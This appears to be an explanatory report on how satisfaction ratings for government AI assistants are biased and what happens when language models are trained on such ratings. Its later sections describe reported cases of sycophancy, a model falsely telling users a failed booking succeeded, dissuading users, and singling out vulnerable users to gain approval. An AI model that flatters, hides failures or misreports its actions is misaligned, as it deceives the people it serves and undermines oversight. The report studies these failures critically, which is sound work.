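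Some doctors respond by hiding the refusal. *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs* draws on interviews with physicians in China, who worried about patients' satisfaction and often refused indirectly. They referred people to a specialist or a pharmacist, and one admitted to making excuses, such as saying the drug was out of stock. A patient who believes the excuse has no reason to blame the doctor, but doesn't learn from it that the drug was unnecessary.

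These interviews are weaker evidence than the benefit surveys because they record clinicians' beliefs about patients, not the patients' own ratings. They also cannot show whether patients object to the refusal itself or to a rushed consultation in which nobody explained it. They do show clinicians changing how they say no because they expect patients to dislike being refused.

### Fair treatment and clear reasons

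Researchers on procedural justice study how people react to both a decision and the way an authority reaches it. Many have found that people care less about the outcome when they think the process was fair. If so, an agency could narrow its favorability gap without changing any answers. Surveys of real applicants can't easily test this, because the process and the outcome tend to vary together. Experiments with vignettes, or short fictional cases, can vary the process while keeping the decision the same.

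Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, ran an experiment in Portugal before the 2017 local elections. They recruited 939 people online, mainly through social networks, and asked them to imagine a mayor with money for only one of two projects: restoring run-down historic sites or making public buildings accessible to disabled people. Participants said which they preferred. The mayor always chose accessibility, so only some participants got the decision they wanted.

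The researchers randomly varied the procedure. Some participants read that citizens had been able to speak at a public meeting, while others read that the executive had decided behind closed doors. Other pairs of descriptions contrasted independent experts with advisers from the mayor's party, and documents open to everyone in advance with documents available only afterwards and on request. A control group learned only the decision.

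A fair procedure raised satisfaction with the council about twice as much as a favorable decision did. In standardized units, which make different effects comparable, the total effect of procedure was between 0.37 and 0.48 in the three comparisons, while that of the outcome was 0.19 or 0.20. The outcome also slightly affected how fair people thought the decision was. That effect was 0.14 and 0.19 in the comparisons about experts and documents, and too small to distinguish from chance in the one about the meeting. These effects on perceived fairness are very small compared with the gaps in Scotland.

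Benefit applicants would probably react less mildly than the Portuguese participants, who had nothing to lose and were choosing between two good causes. Because participants chose the project they preferred, those who favored accessibility may also have differed from the rest in other ways. All three comparisons pointed toward fairness making the outcome matter less, but the effect was statistically significant only for open documents.

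Other experiments have given the opposite ranking. Magalhães and Abril borrowed much of their design from Peter Esaiasson and others, who concluded from a large number of experiments that a favorable outcome does much more than a fair procedure to make people accept a decision. The two findings are compatible, since people can respect a council for how it decided and still reject what it decided. When residents rate a government assistant, it therefore matters whether they think they are rating the agency or a decision. A survey about the agency resembles the Portuguese question, but a thumbs-down beside a reply that begins "you probably don't qualify" seems closer to rejecting a decision.

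*Public Service Experiences*, a larger study by Gillissen, Goubin and de Blok, suggests how much a fair process can help. It used an August 2024 survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. In an experiment, 5,331 respondents read about a local council that was moving its services online. Most then read two comments, supposedly from anonymous residents, that presented the result as good or bad and the process as good or bad. A control group read no comments.

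The control group's average evaluation was 3.63. Among people who read that the result was bad, the average was 0.70 lower than the control group's if the process was also bad, but only 0.22 lower if the process was good. Among those who read that the result was good, it was 0.11 below the control group's after a bad process and 0.11 above it after a good one. A good result therefore raised the average by 0.59 points when the process was bad (0.70 − 0.11) and by 0.33 points when the process was good (0.22 + 0.11), so a good process reduced this effect by a little under half.

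Applying the same proportion to the Scottish figures would reduce a gap of 55 points to about 31. This is a rough illustration at best, because the respondents were reading about other people's experiences, and the bad result was a disappointing website rather than the loss of an income. The comments had even less effect on trust in the council, which fell only when both the result and the process were bad, and then by 0.15 points.

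Gillissen and colleagues also asked people about public services that they or their families had used. Satisfaction with the outcome and a sense of fair treatment were linked about equally strongly to trust in government, but only a sense of fair treatment was clearly linked to lower distrust. However, people who distrust the government may be quicker to see unfairness, so these links don't show whether people's view of the service or their view of the government comes first.

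Social Security Scotland already tries to do what this research recommends. Its decision-making policy is based on dignity, fairness and respect, and staff are supposed to start by trusting what applicants tell them. The gap is still 55 points, even though the figures presumably already reflect any benefit from this approach.

Only 24% of unsuccessful applicants said they understood the decision, so there does seem to be room for clearer reasons. Several refused applicants told the evaluators that the letter hadn't described their situation accurately, and some thought the agency had ignored their supporting information. The Scottish Government's evaluation recommends that every letter show applicants that the agency believes them, explain how it used their evidence, and give detailed reasons why the effects of their condition do or don't meet the criteria. But when people say whether they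 understood a decision, their answer can partly reflect whether they accept it, so clearer letters may raise that 24% less than the agency hopes.

### Advice is not a decision

The Scottish and American applicants were reacting to decisions that gave or refused them money. An assistant that says "you probably don't qualify" hasn't refused anything, and the resident can still rephrase the question, call a helpline or apply. Many questions, such as which form to use for a change of address, also have no answer the resident would prefer. For both reasons, the favorability gap is probably smaller for an assistant than for a benefits agency, perhaps much smaller.

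The effect of a favourable answer on ratings is unlikely to be zero, because people also respond to good news that comes without a decision. In *DWP claimant service and experience survey 2012*, Howat, Norden and Romanou (2013) reported on telephone interviews with 7,022 people claiming benefits from the Department for Work and Pensions. They used regression to sort features of the service into three groups. "Hygiene" factors cause disappointment when missing but don't raise satisfaction when present, "delight" factors raise satisfaction when present but don't cause disappointment when missing, and "performance" factors do both.

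Among every type of claimant, people who were told about other benefits they might be able to claim tended to be very satisfied, and those who weren't told were no more disappointed. For people on disability and carer benefits, getting wrong information led to disappointment, but getting only correct information did not make them any happier. A service would therefore raise its ratings more by mentioning an extra benefit than by correcting a mistake nobody had noticed.

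Such advice can be accurate and very useful. Some of the delighted claimants may also have received the extra money before the interview, in which case they were reacting to more than the news. And a regression on survey answers can't prove that the advice caused the satisfaction.

An assistant also can't soften a refusal by offering the conversation with staff that many Scottish applicants wanted, though it can give the rule, the reason and a link to the official page. If the rating control is beside the reply, people may use it while they are still disappointed and before they have read the explanation properly.

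Researchers could use a vignette experiment to measure the gap in an assistant's ratings between favorable and unfavorable answers. They would randomly assign each participant a fictional household, have the assistant say whether the household qualifies, and compare the ratings. Every answer would be accurate and equally polite, so only the outcome would differ. Participants would care less about the answer than real applicants do, so the experiment would probably understate the gap.

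Even a small gap in ratings between favorable and unfavorable answers could affect an assistant's ratings more than its accuracy does. If the gap were 10 percentage points, an assistant that gave a favorable answer to 14 more people in every 100 would raise its share of good ratings by 1.4 points. GOV.UK Chat would gain the same amount from its entire improvement in accuracy if residents noticed one error in ten.

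## Who rates, and who stays silent?

Refused applicants give an agency lower ratings and seem to answer its surveys less often, so an overall score can hide much of their dissatisfaction. In Scotland's 2024–25 client survey, 8,719 disability benefit applicants said their claims had succeeded and 3,147 said theirs had not, according to the Scottish Government. That is a success rate of 73%, compared with closer to half in the benefits agency's own records.

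Response bias is the error that occurs when the people who rate a service are not representative of everyone who used it. An agency can cause it by leaving some users out of the survey, and it also occurs when some of the people invited are more likely to reply than others. Even a representative group can produce misleading scores, because two people with the same experience may pick different points on the scale. Collecting more ratings in the same way does not fix any of these problems.

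### People the agency doesn't hear from

Social Security Scotland received 36,589 replies to the survey, but only 49% came from people who had applied for a benefit. Another 43% came from people whose existing award had transferred from the Department for Work and Pensions, and 8% from people who get a payment automatically. Refused applicants made up only about a tenth of all respondents. Overall, 77% of respondents rated their experience good or very good, compared with 70% of those who had applied for the adult disability benefit. The agency has good reason to survey people with transferred awards, but their ratings are little evidence of how it treats people it turns down.

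The agency tries to reach all applicants. From June 2024 it gradually introduced automatic invitations by email and text after each decision, and it sends letters to people who gave neither an email address nor a mobile number.

People who abandon an application are harder to reach. The adult disability benefit has two forms. The first asks for personal details, and the second, due within the next eight weeks, asks how the disability affects the applicant. Social Security Scotland's *Adult Disability Payment statistics to 30 April 2025* (2025) reports 340,655 first forms since the benefit began in 2022, but only 278,780 second forms, which is 18% fewer. Some of the missing applicants still had time left, had withdrawn, had failed an identity check, or needed only one form because they were terminally ill, but the rest presumably gave up.

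The agency records people as denied if they don't finish the second form, so some of them may get a survey invitation. But it also asks for a rating at the end of the application, and anyone who stops halfway never sees that question. Some survey respondents complained that the website had logged them out or failed to save their information. The people most frustrated by this may well be the ones who never reached the rating question.

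A rating control beside an assistant's reply also misses some people. A resident who closes the app while waiting for an answer has nothing to rate. If the assistant wrongly tells someone they don't qualify and they never apply, later surveys of applicants won't include them either.

### Reweighting the Scottish result

As the previous section described, 90% of successful disability applicants and 35% of unsuccessful ones said the agency had treated them fairly and respectfully. The overall result depends on how many there are of each:

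overall share = share successful × 90% + share unsuccessful × 35%

With the respondents' own mix of outcomes, this gives 75%, which matches the survey. The table shows the results using the success rates in official records instead.

| Whose outcomes | Successful | Overall share who would say they were treated fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, adult and child benefits | 73% | 75% |
| Applicants in 2024–25, adult and child benefits | 54% | 65% |
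| Adult benefit, all first decisions from 2022 to April 2025 | 49% | 62% |
| Adult benefit, first decisions in most months of 2024–25 | 42% | 58% |

The 54% approval rate is probably the best match for the survey because it covers both benefits in the same year and counts each person once, by their latest outcome. It comes from Social Security Scotland's equalities statistics. The agency reports approving 48% of adult disability applicants and 82% of child applicants, with adult applicants outnumbering child applicants by more than four to one. These statistics include only people whose equalities forms the agency could link to their application.

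The other two rates come from the adult benefit's statistics. The agency had authorized 47% of applications and denied 49%, and applicants had withdrawn the other 4%. The table's success rate of 49% excludes withdrawals. These figures count applications, so a person who applied twice appears twice, and they include refusals that the agency later reversed. They also include people who never finished the second form. Dividing the authorized applications by the number of second forms gives a success rate of about 53% and a fairness result of 64%.

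Survey respondents reported their own outcomes, and about 12% of disability applicants didn't report one. Even if the agency had refused all of them, 64% of respondents would still have succeeded, 10 percentage points above the rate among applicants.

So the survey's figure for how many disability applicants felt fairly treated is probably around 10 points too high, perhaps more. Of all applicants, 54% were successful, compared with 73% of respondents, so successful applicants must have been about 2.4 times as likely to reply as unsuccessful ones. For the adult benefit alone, the ratio is about 2.8.

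Denied applicants may want nothing more to do with the agency. One respondent called their decision unfair but was too stressed to appeal, and someone in that position could easily ignore a survey too. Denied applicants were less likely to answer the American disability surveys, but sampling each outcome separately kept approved applicants from dominating the results.

### A large skew can be harmless

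The survey's respondents differ most visibly from the agency's applicants in age. People aged 16 to 34 made up 44% of applicants in the comparison data but 15% of respondents, while people aged 45 to 64 made up 26% of applicants and 51% of respondents.

Some of this gap reflects which benefits people had applied for. The adult disability benefit accounted for 69% of respondents who had applied for something but only 42% of applicants, while benefits for young families accounted for 14% of those respondents and 31% of applicants. Social Security Scotland (2025) gives respondents' ages for each benefit in its supplementary tables, which makes it possible to adjust for this difference. If respondents had applied for the same mix of benefits as applicants overall, about 22% of them would have been under 35. The mix therefore explains about 7 of the 29 percentage points, and younger people's lower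 willingness to reply probably explains much of the rest.

The skew also appears within the adult disability benefit, where people aged 55 to 64 sent in 24% of applications but 42% of survey replies. (The applications go back to 2022, and some respondents gave the age of a person who had applied for somebody else, so the two figures don't match exactly.)

But age turns out to matter little for the score. When two groups rate a service differently, the error from having too many of one group is roughly:

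error = excess share of the group × difference in ratings

Among disability applicants, 70% of those under 35 said the agency had treated them fairly, compared with 76% of older applicants. Multiplying the 29-point skew in age by this difference of about 6 points gives an error of less than 2 points. The skew in outcomes is smaller, at about 19 points, but ratings differ by 55 points between outcomes, so the error is over 10 points.

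An agency that checks its respondents only against standard demographic categories could therefore wrongly conclude that they represent its applicants. Too few of the Scottish respondents had been refused, but the respondents were within five percentage points of applicants on ethnicity, sexual orientation, transgender status, urban or rural location and neighborhood deprivation. About 33% of them lived in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods, compared with 35% of applicants.

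### Asking at the end of the form

The rating question at the end of the application gets far more answers than the later survey. In one year, Social Security Scotland received 276,610 applications and collected 155,687 of these ratings, a little over one for every two applications. The later survey drew 17,819 replies from people who had applied for a benefit, or about one for every sixteen applications.

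People also get the earlier question before they know the outcome, so those who will be refused have no more reason than anyone else to skip it. Of the people who answered it, 88% rated the application process good or very good, compared with 72% in the later survey.

But the two groups had applied for different benefits, and people applying for disability benefits tend to give lower ratings. If the earlier group had applied for the same mix of benefits as the later one, its figure would have been about 80%. The remaining 8-point difference could come from the long wait, the decision, or the kind of person who answers a survey months afterwards, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

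These ratings also show how much can depend on how people use a scale. Among people who applied online, 53% chose "very good" and 35% "good", compared with 73% and 14% among those who applied by phone. The two channels score almost the same if the agency counts both answers as satisfied, but the phone line scores 20 points higher if only "very good" counts. Phone applicants may have had a better experience, or they may have felt awkward telling a person that the service was less than very good. They also rarely applied for the adult disability benefit, which gets some of the lowest ratings.

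The agency didn't tell respondents to the later survey what the points on the scale meant. That is normal practice, and averaging over thousands of people smooths out many individual rating habits. But habits shared by a whole group don't average out, and an agency could mistake them for differences in service.

### Forty-five replies and a thumbs-up

Ratings of government assistants so far come from much smaller groups. The 64% satisfaction figure for GOV.UK Chat comes from 45 survey replies in a pilot with 641 users, according to the Government Digital Service. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

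1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 45) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

True satisfaction among users like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. This range accounts only for chance and treats the 45 people as a random sample, but 93% of the pilot's users are missing from the survey results. If only half of those missing users were satisfied, the figure for all 641 would be 51%.

The pilot's users weren't typical residents either. They joined through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so nobody with only an Android phone could take part. People who volunteer to test an app are probably more comfortable with technology than the average person with a question about benefits.

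The team analyzed 576 surveys from its earlier website pilot, enough that the margin of error on a 64% result would be only 4 points. The pilot had 10,136 users, so the surveys covered about 6% of them, much the same proportion as in the app. The pilot's larger survey is therefore more precise than the app's, but hardly less vulnerable to response bias.

A thumbs-up and thumbs-down beside every reply, like the control on America.gov, would bring in more ratings, but how many depends on how often people use it. If residents rated 1% of replies, an agency would need about 390,000 replies from each version of an assistant to collect the 3,900 ratings per version that a live comparison can require. Frequent users would also each be counted many times, and a model trained on the ratings could learn to please the few people who give them.

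The score also depends on which residents rate the answer. Suppose 80% of residents are satisfied with an answer, and 1% of satisfied residents and 4% of dissatisfied ones rate it. Out of 10,000 residents, 80 give a thumbs-up and 80 a thumbs-down, so the assistant scores 50%. If satisfied residents were more likely to rate, as the Scottish survey suggests for benefit applicants, the score would be too high.

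A comparison between two versions of the assistant may still be valid, because the same rating habits affect both. But it fails if one version changes who rates. Suppose a slower version leads half of the dissatisfied residents to leave before the rating buttons appear. Thumbs-down ratings fall from 80 to 40 while thumbs-up ratings stay at 80, so the score rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has received a better answer. An agency that chose by score would keep the slower version, even though it drove residents away.

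### Weighting the replies

Statisticians often correct for response bias by giving more weight to people who resemble those who didn't reply. In inverse-probability weighting, each reply counts in proportion to one divided by the probability that such a person would reply:

weighted share satisfied = sum of (y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

Here y is 1 if a person is satisfied and 0 otherwise, p is that person's probability of replying, and both sums cover only the people who replied.

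Reweighting the Scottish result corrects for the higher reply rate among successful applicants. If 540 of 1,000 disability applicants succeeded and 73 of them replied, while 27 of the 460 unsuccessful applicants replied, the reply rates would be 13.5% and 5.9%. Each successful respondent would therefore stand for about 7 people and each unsuccessful one for about 17. The weighted share who felt fairly treated is 65%, as in the table. This estimate is less precise because some replies count for much more than others. The 100 replies give about as much precision as 85 equally weighted ones.

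Social Security Scotland published its survey without such a weight. It explains that every question was optional, so some respondents left out details such as their postcode or date of birth. The survey was anonymous, so the agency can't fill those gaps from its own records. The agency considers anonymity essential for people to feel comfortable being frank, and refused applicants who may apply again have particular reason to want it. But most respondents gave their outcome, so the agency could have published a rough adjustment like the one above alongside the raw figures.

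An agency with an assistant would have an advantage here because its logs include conversations with people who never rate anything. It could use them to work out how often people rate favorable and unfavorable answers, and weight the ratings accordingly. It could do the same for topics, or for long and short conversations.

All of these corrections assume that, within each group, the people who reply are as satisfied as the people who don't. In the Scottish case, they assume that 35% of all refused applicants felt fairly treated, because 35% of refused respondents did. If refused applicants who felt fairly treated were twice as likely to reply as those who did not, only 21% of all refused applicants would have felt fairly treated, and the overall figure would fall from 65% to 58%. If those who felt unfairly treated were twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they wanted to complain, the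 share would be 52% and the overall figure 72%.

The favorability gap would also change, from the 55 points the survey found to 69 under the first assumption or 38 under the second. Both gaps are large, but the survey data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

More detailed records don't remove the difficulty when silence depends on satisfaction. In the thumbs-up example, 80 good and 80 bad ratings came from 10,000 residents, of whom 80% were satisfied. The same ratings would appear if only 50% were satisfied and every resident had a 1.6% chance of rating. No formula can distinguish these two cases using only the ratings, because the chance of replying depends on satisfaction, and the agency doesn't know how satisfied the silent residents are.

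City complaint lines such as 311, which residents of many American cities use to report potholes and fallen trees, raise a similar problem. A street with no complaints may be in good condition, or its residents may not expect a complaint to achieve anything. The city can send an inspector to look at the street, but an agency can't inspect a silent resident's satisfaction, so it has to ask. It could pick a small random sample of people who didn't rate the assistant and try hard to reach them, by phone if necessary and with their consent. If 150 out of 200 answered, the other 50 could still differ from them, but only a quarter of the sample would be missing, compared with more than nine tenths of users in GOV.UK Chat's survey results.

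## What happens to a language model trained on users' ratings?

Skewed ratings do more damage once a developer trains a model on them, because training changes every later answer, including answers to people who never rate anything. No government is known to have done this, but technology companies have, and two have published accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update lasted less than a week. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. After the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, the model flattered users more, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday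 they began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI trains its models with several separately weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

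An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while an agreeable but worse answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores higher, 0.92 to 0.82. If it makes up 50%, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. The two tie at 40%, and above that share training favors the worse answer to this question, even though users' ratings have not changed.

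Besides adding thumbs ratings as a training signal, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined. OpenAI doesn't separate their effects in its account, so readers can't tell how sycophantic the model would have become with the thumbs ratings alone.

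OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

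The live comparison was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward. If users liked being agreed with, that preference would raise the model's score in both training and the test. A government that used thumbs ratings both to train an assistant and to test it would have the same problem.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team used a million examples to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will rate an answer. It then trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety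 stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which Meta trained on expert raters' preferences. Safety scores fell too. Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

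People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. Training on hearts therefore made such replies more common, whether or not the user was leaving. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

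The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts in every 100,000 replies. Meta changed how the model answered everyone to achieve it.

The experiment also had encouraging results. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, so the hearts probably reflected something people valued. The version with the smaller weight gained hearts while losing fairly little helpfulness. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in actual hearts, so the reward model would be useful for predicting which changes users will dislike.

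One of the reward model's faults resembles the favorability gap. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from its training data, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A benefits agency would need a similar safeguard for correct but unwelcome answers. A general safety reward wouldn't provide it, because politely telling someone that they qualify for a payment looks safe even when it is false.

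A later Meta project went further and stopped using such predictions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found several biases in reward models trained on users' reactions:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the reward model favored long answers over questions.
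- Thumbs-ups were concentrated at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.
- Some kinds of conversation attracted a higher share of positive reactions, so the reward model could score the topic instead of the reply.
- The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

GOV.UK Chat now asks a clarifying question when a resident's question is ambiguous, and the bias against such questions means that training on thumbs-ups could undo this improvement. The bias toward certain topics would matter for any assistant that handles both passport renewals and disability claims, since the reward model might learn mainly that people asking about passports are easier to please.

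Meta's team also had a version fail in a live test. The team's reward model, trained mainly on paid raters' preferences, scored the new version's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect prediction. They now use predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate answers when they assemble training data. The project aimed to keep people chatting, so it is better evidence about the weaknesses of thumbs ratings than about accuracy.

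### Why training can increase agreement, or reduce it

Researchers had found a preference for agreement in human ratings before either company published its account. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers in which a person had chosen the better one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the person's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

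Training on such data therefore pushes a model toward both agreement and truth, which conflict when a user holds a false belief. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than persuasive agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

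These raters had no internet access, which put them in much the same position as a resident who doesn't know the rule. Unlike residents, they were judging an answer to someone else's misconception and had nothing to gain from either reply.

The effects of training were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it.

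In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found conflicting results. They measured whether a model praised a poem more when the user claimed to like it. This sycophancy fell when they used a reward model called Starling-RM to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but rose in their main test, which used a larger reward model called UltraRM. Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated preferences, while UltraRM's data included human ones. This is consistent with the bias coming from people, but the difference in size could also explain the different results. However, a language model that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, using Starling-RM as the reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model they had started from.

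Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation that fits both kinds of result. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training against a reward model.) In their idealized version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and all corrections earn the same reward as each other, this becomes:

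share agreeing after training = p × e^(βd) ÷ (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user's false belief before training, and d is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose p is 20% and d is 0.5. Weak training (β = 1) raises the share to 29%, and strong training (β = 4) raises it to 65%. If d is −0.5 instead, strong training cuts the share to 3%. Stronger training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answer earns the higher reward.

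Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user's mistake gets a higher reward than correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting answers by reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average rate of sycophancy could see it fall and miss that it had increased on a large group of questions.

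Training on residents' ratings may produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a misconception will favor a reply that confirms it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an agency should be wary of relying on results from paid raters, since nearly every resident who rates an assistant's reply will have asked the question.

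### A booking that didn't go through

An assistant that can carry out tasks can also raise its ratings by hiding its failures. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with simulated users that produced this behavior.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, they treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

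The experiments covered four settings. The trained model encouraged users who wanted approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling. It agreed strongly with users who had strong political views, however extreme. When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

In the setting closest to a government service, users asked the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. In one example, a simulated user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* and gives the date and theater. The assistant sends the request to a booking tool, which returns an error because its database is down. The user can't see the tool request or the error. The simulated user tended to give a poor rating if the assistant admitted that something had gone wrong.

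After training, the model responded to the error in one of three ways. It told the user that the booking had succeeded, it questioned whether the user should book at all (for instance, by mentioning the weather in New York), or it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

Each of these behaviors has an equivalent in a benefit application. Suppose America.gov now accepts applications, and a resident asks it to submit a claim on the last day before a deadline, while the agency's system is down. An honest assistant would say that the claim hasn't gone through and explain how to make it by phone. One trained like the booking model might say that it has submitted the claim, suggest that such a small payment may not be worth the trouble, or ask another question about the resident's household.

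The false confirmation could do more harm with a claim than with a flight. A traveler with no ticket will find out by the day of departure. Claimants expect to wait weeks or months for a decision, so they may not suspect anything until long after the deadline. An agency could prevent false confirmations by having its own software show the resident either a reference number or the error, but the assistant could still talk people out of claiming.

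At first, all the simulated users in these experiments rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic when the behavior is encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the harmful-habits experiment with a mix of users and reduced the share who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognize those users from notes about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

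In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to use even this meaningless clue to tell them apart. When the notes contained no clue, the model relied on the conversation itself and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

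Testers who sample an assistant's conversations can easily miss harmful answers that only a few users receive. If 2% of users get harmful answers, a random check of 200 conversations will include about four of them. Asking the model to reason in writing before it replied didn't help much either, and the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Safeguards that partly worked

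Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent these behaviors. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits, although it scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests had barely detected the effects of the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

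The other method used a judge model, a separate language model that read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful from the training data. This reduced the harm in some settings, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often failed to recognize this as harmful, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

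More recent work has found another weakness in judge models. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's written comments, then looked at cases where only the revision made with the comments fixed the problem. For answers from real conversations, a strong judge model preferred the corrected version just 34% of the time when a larger model had written the revisions, and 54% when a smaller one had. In a related test, a model was also less accurate at judging errors that it couldn't correct without help. A judge may therefore be least reliable on mistakes caused by the assistant's lack of information.

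The same study has the best evidence for listening to users. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of the real conversations when it had the user's comments and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with comments and 26% without. These numbers are approximate because another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the comment, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's on the real conversations. Agreement was much better on answers where the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, and the comments helped there too.

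The comments helped here because of their content, which a thumbs-down doesn't include. A resident who writes that the office listed on the page closed last month gives the agency a fact it can check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues were also revising individual answers, not training a model on approval, and they first removed comments that reflected only one user's wishes, which left about half. Their results therefore support reading what residents write, but don't show that thumbs ratings are safe to use as a reward.

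### What has changed since the early experiments

The models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are far less capable than the ones governments now use. Harmful behavior also increased when Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters compared with Llama's 8 billion, is still small.

Greater capability could help or hurt. A model that knows the answer might agree with a false belief only 1% of the time before training. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the strong training that took the other model from 20% to 65% would raise this model's rate to just 7%. An assistant that answers from official guidance might benefit in the same way, at least when the guidance is clear. But Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because those methods are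 better at finding whatever earns a high rating.

Developers have also become more cautious. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would delay a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if users liked the new version. An agency that buys a model from a company with such a policy gets some protection, but could lose it by training the model further on its own residents' ratings.

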